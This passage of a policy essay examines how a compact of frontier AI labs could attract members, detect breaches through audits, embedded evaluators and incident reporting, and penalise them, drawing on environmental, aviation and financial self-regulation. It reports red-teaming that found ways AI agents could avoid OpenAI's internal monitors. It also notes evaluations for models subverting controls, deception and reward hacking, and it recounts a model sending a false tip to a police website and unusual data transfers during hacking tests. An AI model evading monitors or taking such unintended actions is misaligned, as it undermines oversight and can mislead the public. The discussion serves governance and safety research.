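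The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, offers two precedents for dealing with outsiders. It could take effect only once at least 11 states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals had ratified it, so early joiners did not have to restrain themselves alone. It also restricted members' trade in the chemicals with states that stayed out. A lab compact could easily copy the first rule, but the second would be harder because companies that agree not to deal with a rival risk breaking competition law.

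### What members must get

The trade restrictions gave states a reason to join that had nothing to do with the ozone layer. Economists call a group a club if its members share a benefit that they can deny to outsiders, and the political scientists Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski applied the idea to voluntary environmental programmes in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*. Everybody breathes the cleaner air, so a firm needs another reason to sign up, and it has to be a benefit reserved for members. Prakash and Potoski argue that this benefit is mainly the programme's good reputation, for which members accept the burden of the rules.

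In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash tested the theory on ISO 14001, an international standard for how a company manages its effects on the environment. Outside auditors certify the facilities that adopt it. Using data on about 3,700 American facilities, they found that joining improved a facility's compliance with government regulations. That is encouraging, but those regulations already existed and inspectors already enforced them. The result is weaker evidence about a club that has to supply the rules as well as the motive to follow them.

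Public trust in AI is like clean air for the labs. If the Joint Commitment increases that trust, a lab that never signed also benefits. Trade associations have the same problem because, as Nash observes, firms can benefit from their lobbying without joining. She finds that associations have imposed environmental codes mainly in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy, a description that increasingly fits frontier AI.

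A government can offer members more than a good reputation. The US Environmental Protection Agency's Performance Track gave members a low priority for routine inspections and less paperwork, benefits that Coglianese and Nash say no private club could match. Fewer inspections would be a poor reward for AI companies because they lower the chance of catching a breach. Governments could instead offer a preference in government contracts or an easier way to show compliance with a law, neither of which would reduce inspections. The EU offers the easier way to show compliance to companies that sign its code for general-purpose AI.

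The benefit of membership limits how large a fine can be. Suppose membership brings a lab 30 units per quarter that outsiders do not get, following the rules costs 20, and the other labs will keep their word whether or not this one stays. With a discount factor of 0.9, membership is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100, counting from the current quarter. The lab will join if entry costs less than 100 and, once inside, will pay a fine of up to 100 to remain. The fine of 182 that deterred cheating in the earlier example with false alarms would make it leave.

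The compact could raise the exclusive benefit from 30 to about 38, or make departure cost at least 82. It could also write the fine into a contract, so that a lab still owes it after leaving. A notice period would also help, because a lab that must follow the rules for six months after resigning can't resign to launch an untested model a few days later.

### Joining for cover

When membership improves a firm's reputation, it attracts firms with bad records as well as good ones. Those with the worst records are the most eager to join because they have the most to gain from looking respectable. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses this problem, known as adverse selection, alongside free riding and moral hazard. Moral hazard arises after firms join, when they make less effort because membership protects them.

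In a 2003 study, Lenox and Jennifer Nash tested for adverse selection by examining whether firms that polluted more than others in their industry were more or less likely to join trade association programmes. They studied four American programmes, covering chemical makers, chemical distributors, textile firms, and paper and forestry companies. The chemical makers' programme, Responsible Care, attracted dirtier firms. At the time, it lacked effective outside inspection and any means of punishing members, according to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. The forestry programme, whose association had expelled members for failing to comply, attracted cleaner firms. Expulsion is a plausible explanation for the difference, because a firm that expects to fail has little reason to join a group that will publicly expel it. But four programmes are too few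 to prove this, since the industries differed in many other ways.

The labs' compacts have neither safeguard, so a signature reveals very little about the lab that signed. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, the year in which all 20 Seoul signatories were due to have one. Some signatories may have published earlier and made no updates that year, so the gap only suggests that others missed the deadline. If the public comes to see such signatures as meaningless, careful labs lose their reward for signing and may stop doing so.

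Expelling a careless lab from a compact is riskier than expelling a careless paper company from a forestry association, because the compact may also lose its only means of knowing what the lab is building. It would be safer to suspend the lab's benefits and vote while still requiring it to report and to admit auditors, though this works only if a contract obliges the lab to do both.

### Twitter and the disinformation code

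In October 2018, Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the European Union's Code of Practice on Disinformation, along with several advertising bodies. They promised, among other things, to make political advertising more transparent, act against fake accounts and help researchers study disinformation. Any signatory could withdraw by giving notice. A 2020 European Commission review found that the companies applied the code unevenly and that it lacked good measures of progress. In June 2022, 34 companies and organisations signed a much longer version with 44 commitments. Each signatory chose which commitments to accept and could still leave when it wanted.

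Twitter signed too, four months before Elon Musk bought it. Its first progress report, in early 2023, had less detail than those of the other large platforms, and the Commission criticised it publicly. In May Twitter left the code. Nobody could fine it for leaving or hold it to what it had promised. Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge, could only warn the company that "you can run but you can't hide", referring to a law that was about to apply.

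From August 2023, the Digital Services Act required the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to public debate and elections, with fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. Those duties still applied to Twitter, by then called X, even though it had left the code. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included poor advertising transparency and obstructing researchers' access to data, both subjects the code had covered.

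The code itself has operated under the Act since July 2025. Joining remains voluntary, but large platforms that sign must pay for a yearly independent audit of their commitments, and the Commission can consider compliance when it judges whether a platform has reduced its risks. Before the change made commitments harder to escape, several platforms dropped some of theirs, and Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube.

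A lab that leaves the Joint Commitment today would be in the same position as Twitter when it left the EU's voluntary disinformation code in May 2023, except where a law such as California's imposes the same duties. The European experience suggests writing the few most important duties into law and accepting that companies will then cut back their other commitments.

### The entrenchment objection

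Once a compact is valuable to join and hard to leave, its founders can also use it to keep rivals out. Robert Pitofsky, then chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, generally favoured self-regulation but warned in *Self-Regulation and Antitrust* that it gives firms a chance, often out of public sight, to harm competitors they fear they cannot beat in the market. Fixed costs can also harm smaller competitors without anyone intending it. If audits and testing cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a lab with revenue of $20 billion and 20% for a lab with revenue of $100 million.

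Privacy law provides some evidence that rules can favour large firms without being designed to. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used before and after the EU's data protection rules took effect in May 2018. Within a week, the sites' use of these suppliers for European visitors had fallen by 15 per cent. Sites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so the market became about 17 per cent more concentrated. The rules were binding, however, and the effect faded over the following months.

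One response is to exempt every developer below a capability threshold. Under the plan for the Standards Authority, Meta and many open-source developers would stay outside the first round of assessments until their models reached such a threshold, 李 reports. This would protect most small companies. But the incumbents would set the threshold, and the exemption would do less for a challenger just below it, the firm most likely to unseat one of them.

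Duties can also increase with a developer's size. California requires every frontier developer to publish basic information about a new model and to report serious incidents, but it requires a safety framework only from those above a revenue threshold. But a small lab's model can be as dangerous as a large lab's, so it makes more sense to give every frontier model the same examination and charge each developer according to its revenue.

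Seats for smaller developers would help if those seats came with a vote on who qualifies. Pitofsky stressed clear and fair procedures, which here would mean published admission criteria, written reasons for a refusal, and a right of appeal.

The objection is weakest at the frontier. For a lab that spends $1 billion on training a model, $20 million of testing adds 2 per cent, and the cost of computing keeps out far more competitors than auditing could. The objection is much stronger against rules that also cover smaller developers. Exempting them does not entirely solve their problem. Nolan reports that some people who work with open models worry that customers will come to prefer closed ones that look "government-approved", so a compact should let exempt developers take its tests if they want to.

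## How a breach is detected

In the compliance condition, the chance of detection, *p*, was given. At 25 per cent the lab in the example cheated, and at 60 per cent it kept its pledge without any penalty. For a real lab, the chance of detection depends mostly on information rules, which set what the lab must record, who may inspect it, what the inspector may publish and how fast they must all act.

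### From the record to the public

Suppose a lab makes 12 releases a year. An auditor examines three at random, using a check that catches 80 per cent of breaches. If the lab breaks the rules on one release, the auditor has a 3/12 × 0.8 = 20 per cent chance of catching it. In the earlier example, where the lab valued the compact's future at 180 and gained 100 from a breach, it would expect to lose only 36, so it would cheat. To deter the lab, the compact could add a penalty of 320 or have the auditor examine nine of the 12 releases.

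Even the 20 per cent figure is based on the assumptions that the lab keeps complete records and that the auditor may report anything it finds. The next table drops both assumptions and uses invented figures.

| What has to happen | Chance | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| The lab's records contain evidence of the breach | 90% | 90% |
| The auditor picks that release | 25% | 22.5% |
| The auditor's check catches the breach | 80% | 18% |
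| The terms of access let the auditor report it | 75% | 13.5% |

Because the chances multiply, improving the lowest one helps most. Auditing six releases instead of three would double the overall chance of detection to 27 per cent, whereas a perfect check would raise it only to about 17. The table also overstates how well records reveal deliberate cheating, because a lab that cheats will try not to leave the evidence that an honest mistake usually would.

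Random audits are much better at catching repeated breaches than single ones. If a lab cheats on all 12 releases and each audit has a 20 per cent chance of missing the breach, three audits will all miss it less than 1 per cent of the time (0.2³). But a lab has most reason to cheat on the one launch that could put it ahead, and a random sample will probably skip that launch. A compact would do better to audit every major launch and a random sample of the minor updates, without telling the lab in advance which updates will be audited.

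Records can have large gaps even at a lab that wants to keep them. In the summer of 2026, two researchers from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published that October, describes several ways an agent could have avoided the monitors. When the testing began, the system did not cover any runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every such run for its most capable models.

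The timing of an inspection also matters. Outside testers have usually received a model after training, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face hack, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. For breaches like this, the third row of the table would be zero however good the test was. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it evaluates models and wants earlier access for itself, but the point about timing holds regardless.

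An auditor also needs something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an outsider could show to be false, and nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor can then report only a general impression, which a lab can dispute indefinitely. Until the science improves, auditors will be more useful to a compact if they check whether the lab did what it said it would do than if they judge whether its models are safe.

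### Scoring what companies disclose

The 2023 White House commitments gave nobody inspection rights, so outsiders had to rely on what the companies chose to publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point if its own public documents, gathered up to 31 December 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on about 76 per cent of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

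| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average score was about 53 per cent. The top six were the six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best on this, each meeting two of the three indicators, and only Anthropic gave evidence of a programme against insider threats.

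The 11 companies that scored zero on security may still guard their weights. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required a company to publish anything. A company with excellent security would score zero if it published nothing about it, and it might have a good reason not to, because the details would help a thief. Some of the 11 hardly develop models at all, so they have few weights to protect.

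The scores can also be too high. Fourteen companies received full scores for marking AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they make no models that produce either. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct worked against the same goal, since the commitment never defined what protecting children involves.

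The study therefore measures disclosure. It can show that the public cannot check a promise, which is a serious finding for weight security, but it cannot establish that a company broke one. It also cannot show whether the pledges changed anything, since a company may have been doing the same things before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, on what they did to meet each part of it. Anthropic already keeps a web page that matches its actions to its promises.

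Other researchers have graded the labs' safety frameworks, which the companies also write themselves. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria based on how other dangerous industries manage risk. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A framework that combined the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 52 per cent. Almost none set a numerical limit on tolerable risk or named a level of capability at which the company would pause development.

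These grades measure how ambitious a company's framework is more than whether the company follows it. A company could score 35 per cent and follow its framework fully, or score 52 per cent and ignore it. Grading is useful at an earlier stage of a compact, when members are deciding whether a framework is strict enough to meet the pledge. After that, someone has to check what the company is actually doing.

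### Evaluators inside the labs

Until 2026, outside evaluators tested models only briefly before release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), companies gave the longest continuous period they had allowed an outside evaluator for this testing. One company answered more than three weeks and another more than two.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since let evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company laptops, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, as reported in IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations with narrower tasks:

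- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the size of the team as six and the length of the pilot as four months.
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and has provisionally agreed to test the company's monitors again.
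- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will review whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task.
- **Goodfire**, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work.

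Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in enough detail to compare them with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Just over 11 weeks for an assessment that ended on 29 October 2026 | Six weeks from early December 2026; both sides intend a fuller assessment in early 2027 |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | A handful of models, selected tests and records; OpenAI decides on any further request |
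| Redaction | Anthropic can require it | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Veto | None over publication | None over the report as a whole, but Transluce may not publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Payment | None; free use of Anthropic's models | None; OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment |

Redaction has already proved to be the weak point. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The evaluators held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing, staff and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models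 About Twice as Fast* (2026), a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a safety report should not spread a recipe for faster AI research. But the terms it acted under are less clear. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, relays Anthropic's statement that it can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR, however, describes a right to redact any non-public information in its November report. The work began two months before Anthropic announced its policy, so older terms may have applied to the report. If they did not, the categories are much wider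 than Anthropic's description suggests.

METR kept the right to tell readers that redactions had affected its conclusions, and it may publicly call a redaction unjustified. Apollo has negotiated a similar right at OpenAI. Readers then at least know how much they are taking on trust. They can also compare METR's earlier assessment of the risks from internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies withheld nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions. Labs seem more willing to reveal how their models behave than how fast their research is progressing, but a pledge to slow down would require them to reveal that speed.

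Even so, the access let METR notice within three months that Anthropic had read a borderline result on its own threshold in its own favour, which no reader of the public documents could have done. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate there was just under two, and it conceded that the true figure might well be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's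 early warning threshold.

OpenAI's arrangements have drawn more criticism. Sam Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers think the result falls far short. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, but he welcomes the programme because it is voluntary and the assessors are credible. He thinks it may well satisfy the Joint Commitment, which asks only for an independent auditor.

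Two of OpenAI's terms would make it harder to detect breaches of an enforceable compact. The first bans publishing results about internal models, which hides the period before release from the public, when Apollo expects some of the worst dangers to arise. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board does receive the complete findings, and Transluce can bring it complaints about access, but the other members of a compact would learn nothing. The second term bars Apollo from publishing what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it in some other way. This protects OpenAI from gossip and honest error, but it also means that Apollo must in effect ask OpenAI's permission to repeat an employee's report of a breach that it cannot otherwise establish. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may at least say so.

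Assessors may also have to wait before publishing what they find. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, for example, include time to fix problems first, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, September 2026). In computer security, researchers who find a hole in a program have long told its maker privately and then published after a fixed period, often 90 days, whether or not the maker has repaired it. A compact could set a similar limit on the wait before publication, and a shorter one for notifying its own secretary.

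Neither METR nor Transluce takes a fee, which removes the most familiar conflict of interest in auditing. METR also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, and relies on individuals, charities and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. But evaluators still depend on the labs for access. OpenAI approves each Transluce employee who enters the building and can decline to invite the organisation back, and an evaluator that specialises in frontier labs has few others to study.

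A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much the choice of auditor matters. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied factories that by law had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the normal system, auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80 per cent less likely to pass a reading that was over the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. Because the researchers made several changes at once, the experiment does not isolate the effect of assignment. But a compact could copy the whole package quite cheaply by having members pay into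 a fund and the secretary send the evaluators.

### When something has already gone wrong

Auditors look for breaches that may have happened, while incident reports cover events that are known to have happened. In the summer of 2026, one incident was reported quickly and another slowly.

On 28 July, security monitoring at the AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers during hacking tests of OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. A day later, Irregular, a company that also tests models for OpenAI, reported a separate incident in its own exercises.

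The same month, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information on unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case in October, along with other unintended actions by its models on real websites. According to reports that month in Fortune and The Business Times, the tip took two months to detect and report, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

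The harm in Philadelphia was slight, but the delay would have been the same for a more harmful message. The institute had an alarm on outgoing traffic. A reporting deadline cannot replace such an alarm, because the reporting period normally starts when the company discovers the incident. California's law, for instance, gives developers 15 days from discovery. A lab that rarely checks its logs will discover few incidents and so owe few reports. A compact therefore also needs to require labs to look for incidents, for example by reviewing within a week everything that a model under test has sent to the live internet.

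A late report weakens deterrence in the same way as a late fine. For a lab that values next quarter's profit at half of this quarter's, a loss that arrives two months late counts for about 63 per cent of its size (0.5 to the power of two-thirds). For a more patient lab, which values next quarter's profit at 90 per cent of this quarter's, the same loss counts for 93 per cent.

None of the labs' compacts sets a deadline for reporting incidents. Labs also can't tell whether a competitor has skipped a federal review of a new model, because officials have reportedly finished the August 2026 framework for those reviews but have not published it. Officials could publish a list of the models they had reviewed, with dates, and still keep the tests and thresholds secret. The list would pose little security risk and would let each lab see that the others were taking part.

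### How aviation gets people to report themselves

Labs know about their near misses long before any auditor does, and the easiest way to learn of them is to have labs report them voluntarily. American aviation has used voluntary reporting for half a century.

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had an internal reporting scheme and had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned the pilots at TWA.

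The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a national reporting programme the following year. Pilots distrusted it because the agency receiving their reports could also suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which does not penalise anyone who reports, took over the reports, and the programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics have since sent in more than two million accounts of mistakes and hazards. NASA's analysts remove the names, issue warnings about dangers they find, and put the anonymous accounts into a public database.

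Reporters also get limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation by some other route, it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, provided that the pilot

- sent NASA a report within ten days,
- did not break the rule deliberately,
- was not involved in an accident or a crime, and
- has had no other violation in the past five years.

The finding of a violation still goes on the pilot's record.

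The immunity has to be generous because an offender who stays silent may never be caught. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent, a fine of 100 costs a silent offender 20 on average. Halving the fine for offenders who confess would still leave them paying 50, so they would do better to keep quiet. Confessing costs less than silence only if the discount is more than 80 per cent. The worse a compact's inspections are, the larger the discount has to be.

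Since the 1990s many airlines have run their own reporting programmes, in which a committee from the company, the union and the FAA reviews each report and usually prescribes training instead of punishment. A national system set up in 2007 and run by the nonprofit MITRE pools these reports with data from aircraft recorders. An airline can use it to compare itself with the industry average without seeing any competitor's figures.

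A joint group of government and industry used such data to choose its safety measures, and the FAA estimates that the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008. Reporting can't account for the whole drop, because airlines also installed better systems to warn of terrain and other aircraft during those years. Voluntary reports also can't show whether a mistake is becoming more common. If reports of it double, pilots may be making it twice as often or may have become more willing to admit it.

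Leniency can also become collusion. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA, under a voluntary disclosure programme for companies, that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. A company that disclosed a violation was supposed to stop it at once, but Southwest kept flying the planes for more than a week, and an FAA supervisor on friendly terms with the airline allowed it. Two FAA inspectors made this public, and Southwest eventually paid $7.5 million.

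A report helps only if somebody acts on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan airport, and 67 people died. Using data that had been available to the FAA before the crash, investigators found 15,214 occasions in just over three years when helicopters and airliners had come too close near the airport.

A programme for frontier labs could copy much of this. The body that receives reports should have no power to punish, which would rule out the compact's own secretary. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members already agree to share information on threats, might be acceptable to the labs but would hardly seem neutral to anyone else. A university or public research agency could play a role closer to NASA's.

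Anonymity would be harder to protect than it is in NASA's reporting system, which covers hundreds of thousands of pilots. With six signatories, a detail such as the size of a training run could identify the lab. Reports might have to stay within the group for some months, or appear only as yearly summaries. It would also be safer to grant immunity to individual engineers than to companies, because a pilot who reports a mistake seldom made any money from it, while a lab that admits to skipping a test may already have won customers as a result.

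Airlines report voluntarily even though they compete, and nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, so similar arrangements could work for labs that may also fear helping competitors. Airlines have compulsory reporting as well. They must notify federal investigators of an accident immediately, and a voluntary report to NASA gives them no immunity for it. The equivalent for AI would be to require labs to report a break-in to somebody else's network by a short deadline, and to offer confidentiality for reports of failed attempts.

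## What a breach costs

Payoff rules set the penalty for a breach once an auditor or an incident report has exposed it. A full payoff rule specifies who imposes the penalty, how it rises with repeated breaches, and who keeps the money. The labs' compacts have no such rules.

### Why penalties start small

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom draws on research by the political scientist Margaret McKean to describe how three Japanese villages, Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanoka, punished people who took too much from their shared mountain land. The villages opened the land for cutting on set dates, and detectives patrolled on horseback in pairs to catch anyone who came early. A detective could demand cash and saké from an offender and keep both. The village confiscated whatever the offender had cut and held his horse and tools until he paid a further fine, which depended on how serious the offence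 was and how quickly he made amends. In the worst cases, the villagers cut off all contact with the offender or banished him.

A former detective from Hirano remembered catching thirty people at once, including the heads of leading households. They needed poles to support their vegetables, and they believed the headman had set the opening date too late to save the crop. The village still fined them, but they paid with a donation to the village school instead of the usual saké.

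Ostrom thought a small first penalty was useful mainly because it shows the offender that somebody is watching and shows everyone else that rule-breakers get caught. A person who made a mistake or faced an emergency can pay it without much resentment and stay in the group. Heavier penalties are for people who have broken the rules too often for it to be a mistake. Labs would need similar tolerance for false alarms and honest disagreements about what a clause means.

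But a small fine can backfire. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for parents who collected their children late. Late pickups at those six roughly doubled, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra childcare, and a lab might treat a $50,000 fee for a late safety report as the price of another month. A compact would do better to start with a notice that carries no fine but requires a written reply, and to impose fines only when they are large enough to deter labs.

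The later penalties also have to be real. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue that regulators should begin with persuasion, move up through warnings and fines, and have the power to close a business as a last resort. Persuasion works better when the company knows the regulator can go further.

### Six sanctions for a compact

A compact of labs could use six sanctions, from the mildest to the most severe.

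| Sanction | Who could apply it | Would a rich lab notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Private notice | The compact's secretary | Its safety staff would; its investors would not |
| Published finding | The secretary, or an auditor whose contract allows it | Yes, if customers, investors or officials act on it |
| Fee | The secretary, under a signed contract that a court can enforce | Only if the fee rises with the lab's revenue or its gain from the breach |
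| Forfeited bond | A bank that holds the money, once an independent judge has found a breach | Yes, if the bond is large enough |
| Suspension | An independent panel | Only if the lab loses a benefit it uses |
| Expulsion | An independent panel | Only if customers, insurers or governments insist on membership |

The size of the lab matters most for fees. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* cites a leaked filing that put Anthropic's 2025 revenue at $4.6 billion. At that rate the company earned $1 million about every two hours, so a fixed fee of $1 million would hardly affect a decision to launch.

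A bond is money that a lab hands over in advance and loses if it breaches the rules. This stops a lab from escaping a fine by resigning. In the earlier example, a lab would leave the compact rather than pay a fine of 182, because membership was worth only 100 to it. If the lab had already deposited 182 with a bank, it could not recover the money by leaving.

But a cash deposit would be expensive for an impatient lab. A lab that values next quarter's profit at 90 per cent of this quarter's loses about 18 per quarter by leaving 182 idle. That is more than the 10 it gains from membership, so it would not join. A bank guarantee is cheaper: the lab pays the bank a fee, and the bank promises to pay the 182 if the judge finds a breach. At 1 or 2 per cent a year, the fee would be less than 1 per quarter.

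A suspended lab could lose its vote, its right to advertise its membership, or a preference in government contracts. It should not lose access to warnings about attacks, because that would make its models easier to steal. Delaying the lab's next release would hurt it more than any of these penalties, since time is a rich lab's scarcest resource. But competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back one another's products.

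### How FINRA disciplines its members

FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation on which Hassabis based his proposal, uses most of these steps. For a small lapse it can send a private cautionary letter, which does not count as formal discipline. For breaches of certain minor rules it has a quick procedure with fines of up to $2,500. In serious cases it can publicly censure a firm, impose a larger fine, order it to repay customers, and suspend or expel it. It can also bar an individual from the industry for life. Its guidelines recommend a range of fines for common offences and harsher penalties for repeat offenders.

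FINRA has penalised the trading app Robinhood several times as the company grew.

| Date | Main failings | Fine | Share of the company's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | Not checking that customers got the best price | $1.25 million | About 0.5% (2019) |
| June 2021 | Misleading customers, outages, careless approval of risky trading | $57 million, plus $12.6 million to customers | About 6% (2020) |
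| March 2025 | Weak controls on money laundering, among others | $26 million, plus $3.75 million to customers | About 1% (2024) |

The second fine was FINRA's largest at the time. The third was for different failings, so it did not have to be larger, but Robinhood's revenue had tripled and the fine would have mattered much less to the company. A penalty scale set in dollars deters a company less as it grows, and frontier labs grow faster than brokers.

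FINRA's power comes mainly from controlling who may do business. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that FINRA could not sue to collect its fines. Brokers pay anyway, because FINRA can suspend or expel those who don't, and federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong. A private compact between labs would lack this power, because an expelled lab could keep selling its models.

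The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can overturn FINRA's penalties, bring its own cases against brokers and punish FINRA itself. In 1996 it censured FINRA's predecessor, which had failed to police dealers on the Nasdaq market and agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement. This is the clearest example of how an enforcer can be punished for doing nothing. SEC review also protects FINRA's members. In November 2024 a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably could not lawfully end a firm's business on its own authority.

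In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) proposes that Congress give the Frontier Model Forum similar powers under a new federal agency. The Forum could fine a lab, suspend a model released without the required tests, or in extreme cases ban the lab from the industry. If the Forum failed to act, the agency could sue. Thomas also mentions complaints that FINRA has a conflict of interest because it spends the fines it collects. Törbel's official, who kept half of each fine, had the same conflict. A compact could avoid this by sending fines to a charity that has no part in its decisions.

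### What rivals may agree on

When labs in a compact punish a member, competitors are acting together against one of their own, which raises antitrust concerns. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the justification. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to competition.

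Labs can usually share warnings about threats, or write a common safety test that each is free to use, but how they adopt the test matters. In 1980, a proposal to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring lost by four votes at a fire safety association's annual meeting, after makers of steel pipes packed the meeting with about 230 recruits to vote against it. A plastic pipe maker sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court held that the steel companies were not immune from antitrust law.

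Jointly excluding an offender is legally riskier. In the 1930s an American guild of dress designers tried to stop other manufacturers from copying its members' designs. It sent shoppers into stores to look for copies, audited its members' books, fined offenders and ran tribunals with a right of appeal. Members also refused to supply any store that sold copies. Despite these procedures, the Supreme Court ruled against the guild in 1941 because its members had used a boycott to suppress competition.

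Courts allow some expulsions. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative's expulsion of a shop was not automatically illegal, because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something the shop needed to compete. By that reasoning, a compact could probably withdraw its safety label from a lab after a fair hearing. If Nvidia agreed with the other signatories to stop selling chips to that lab, the agreement would be much harder to defend.

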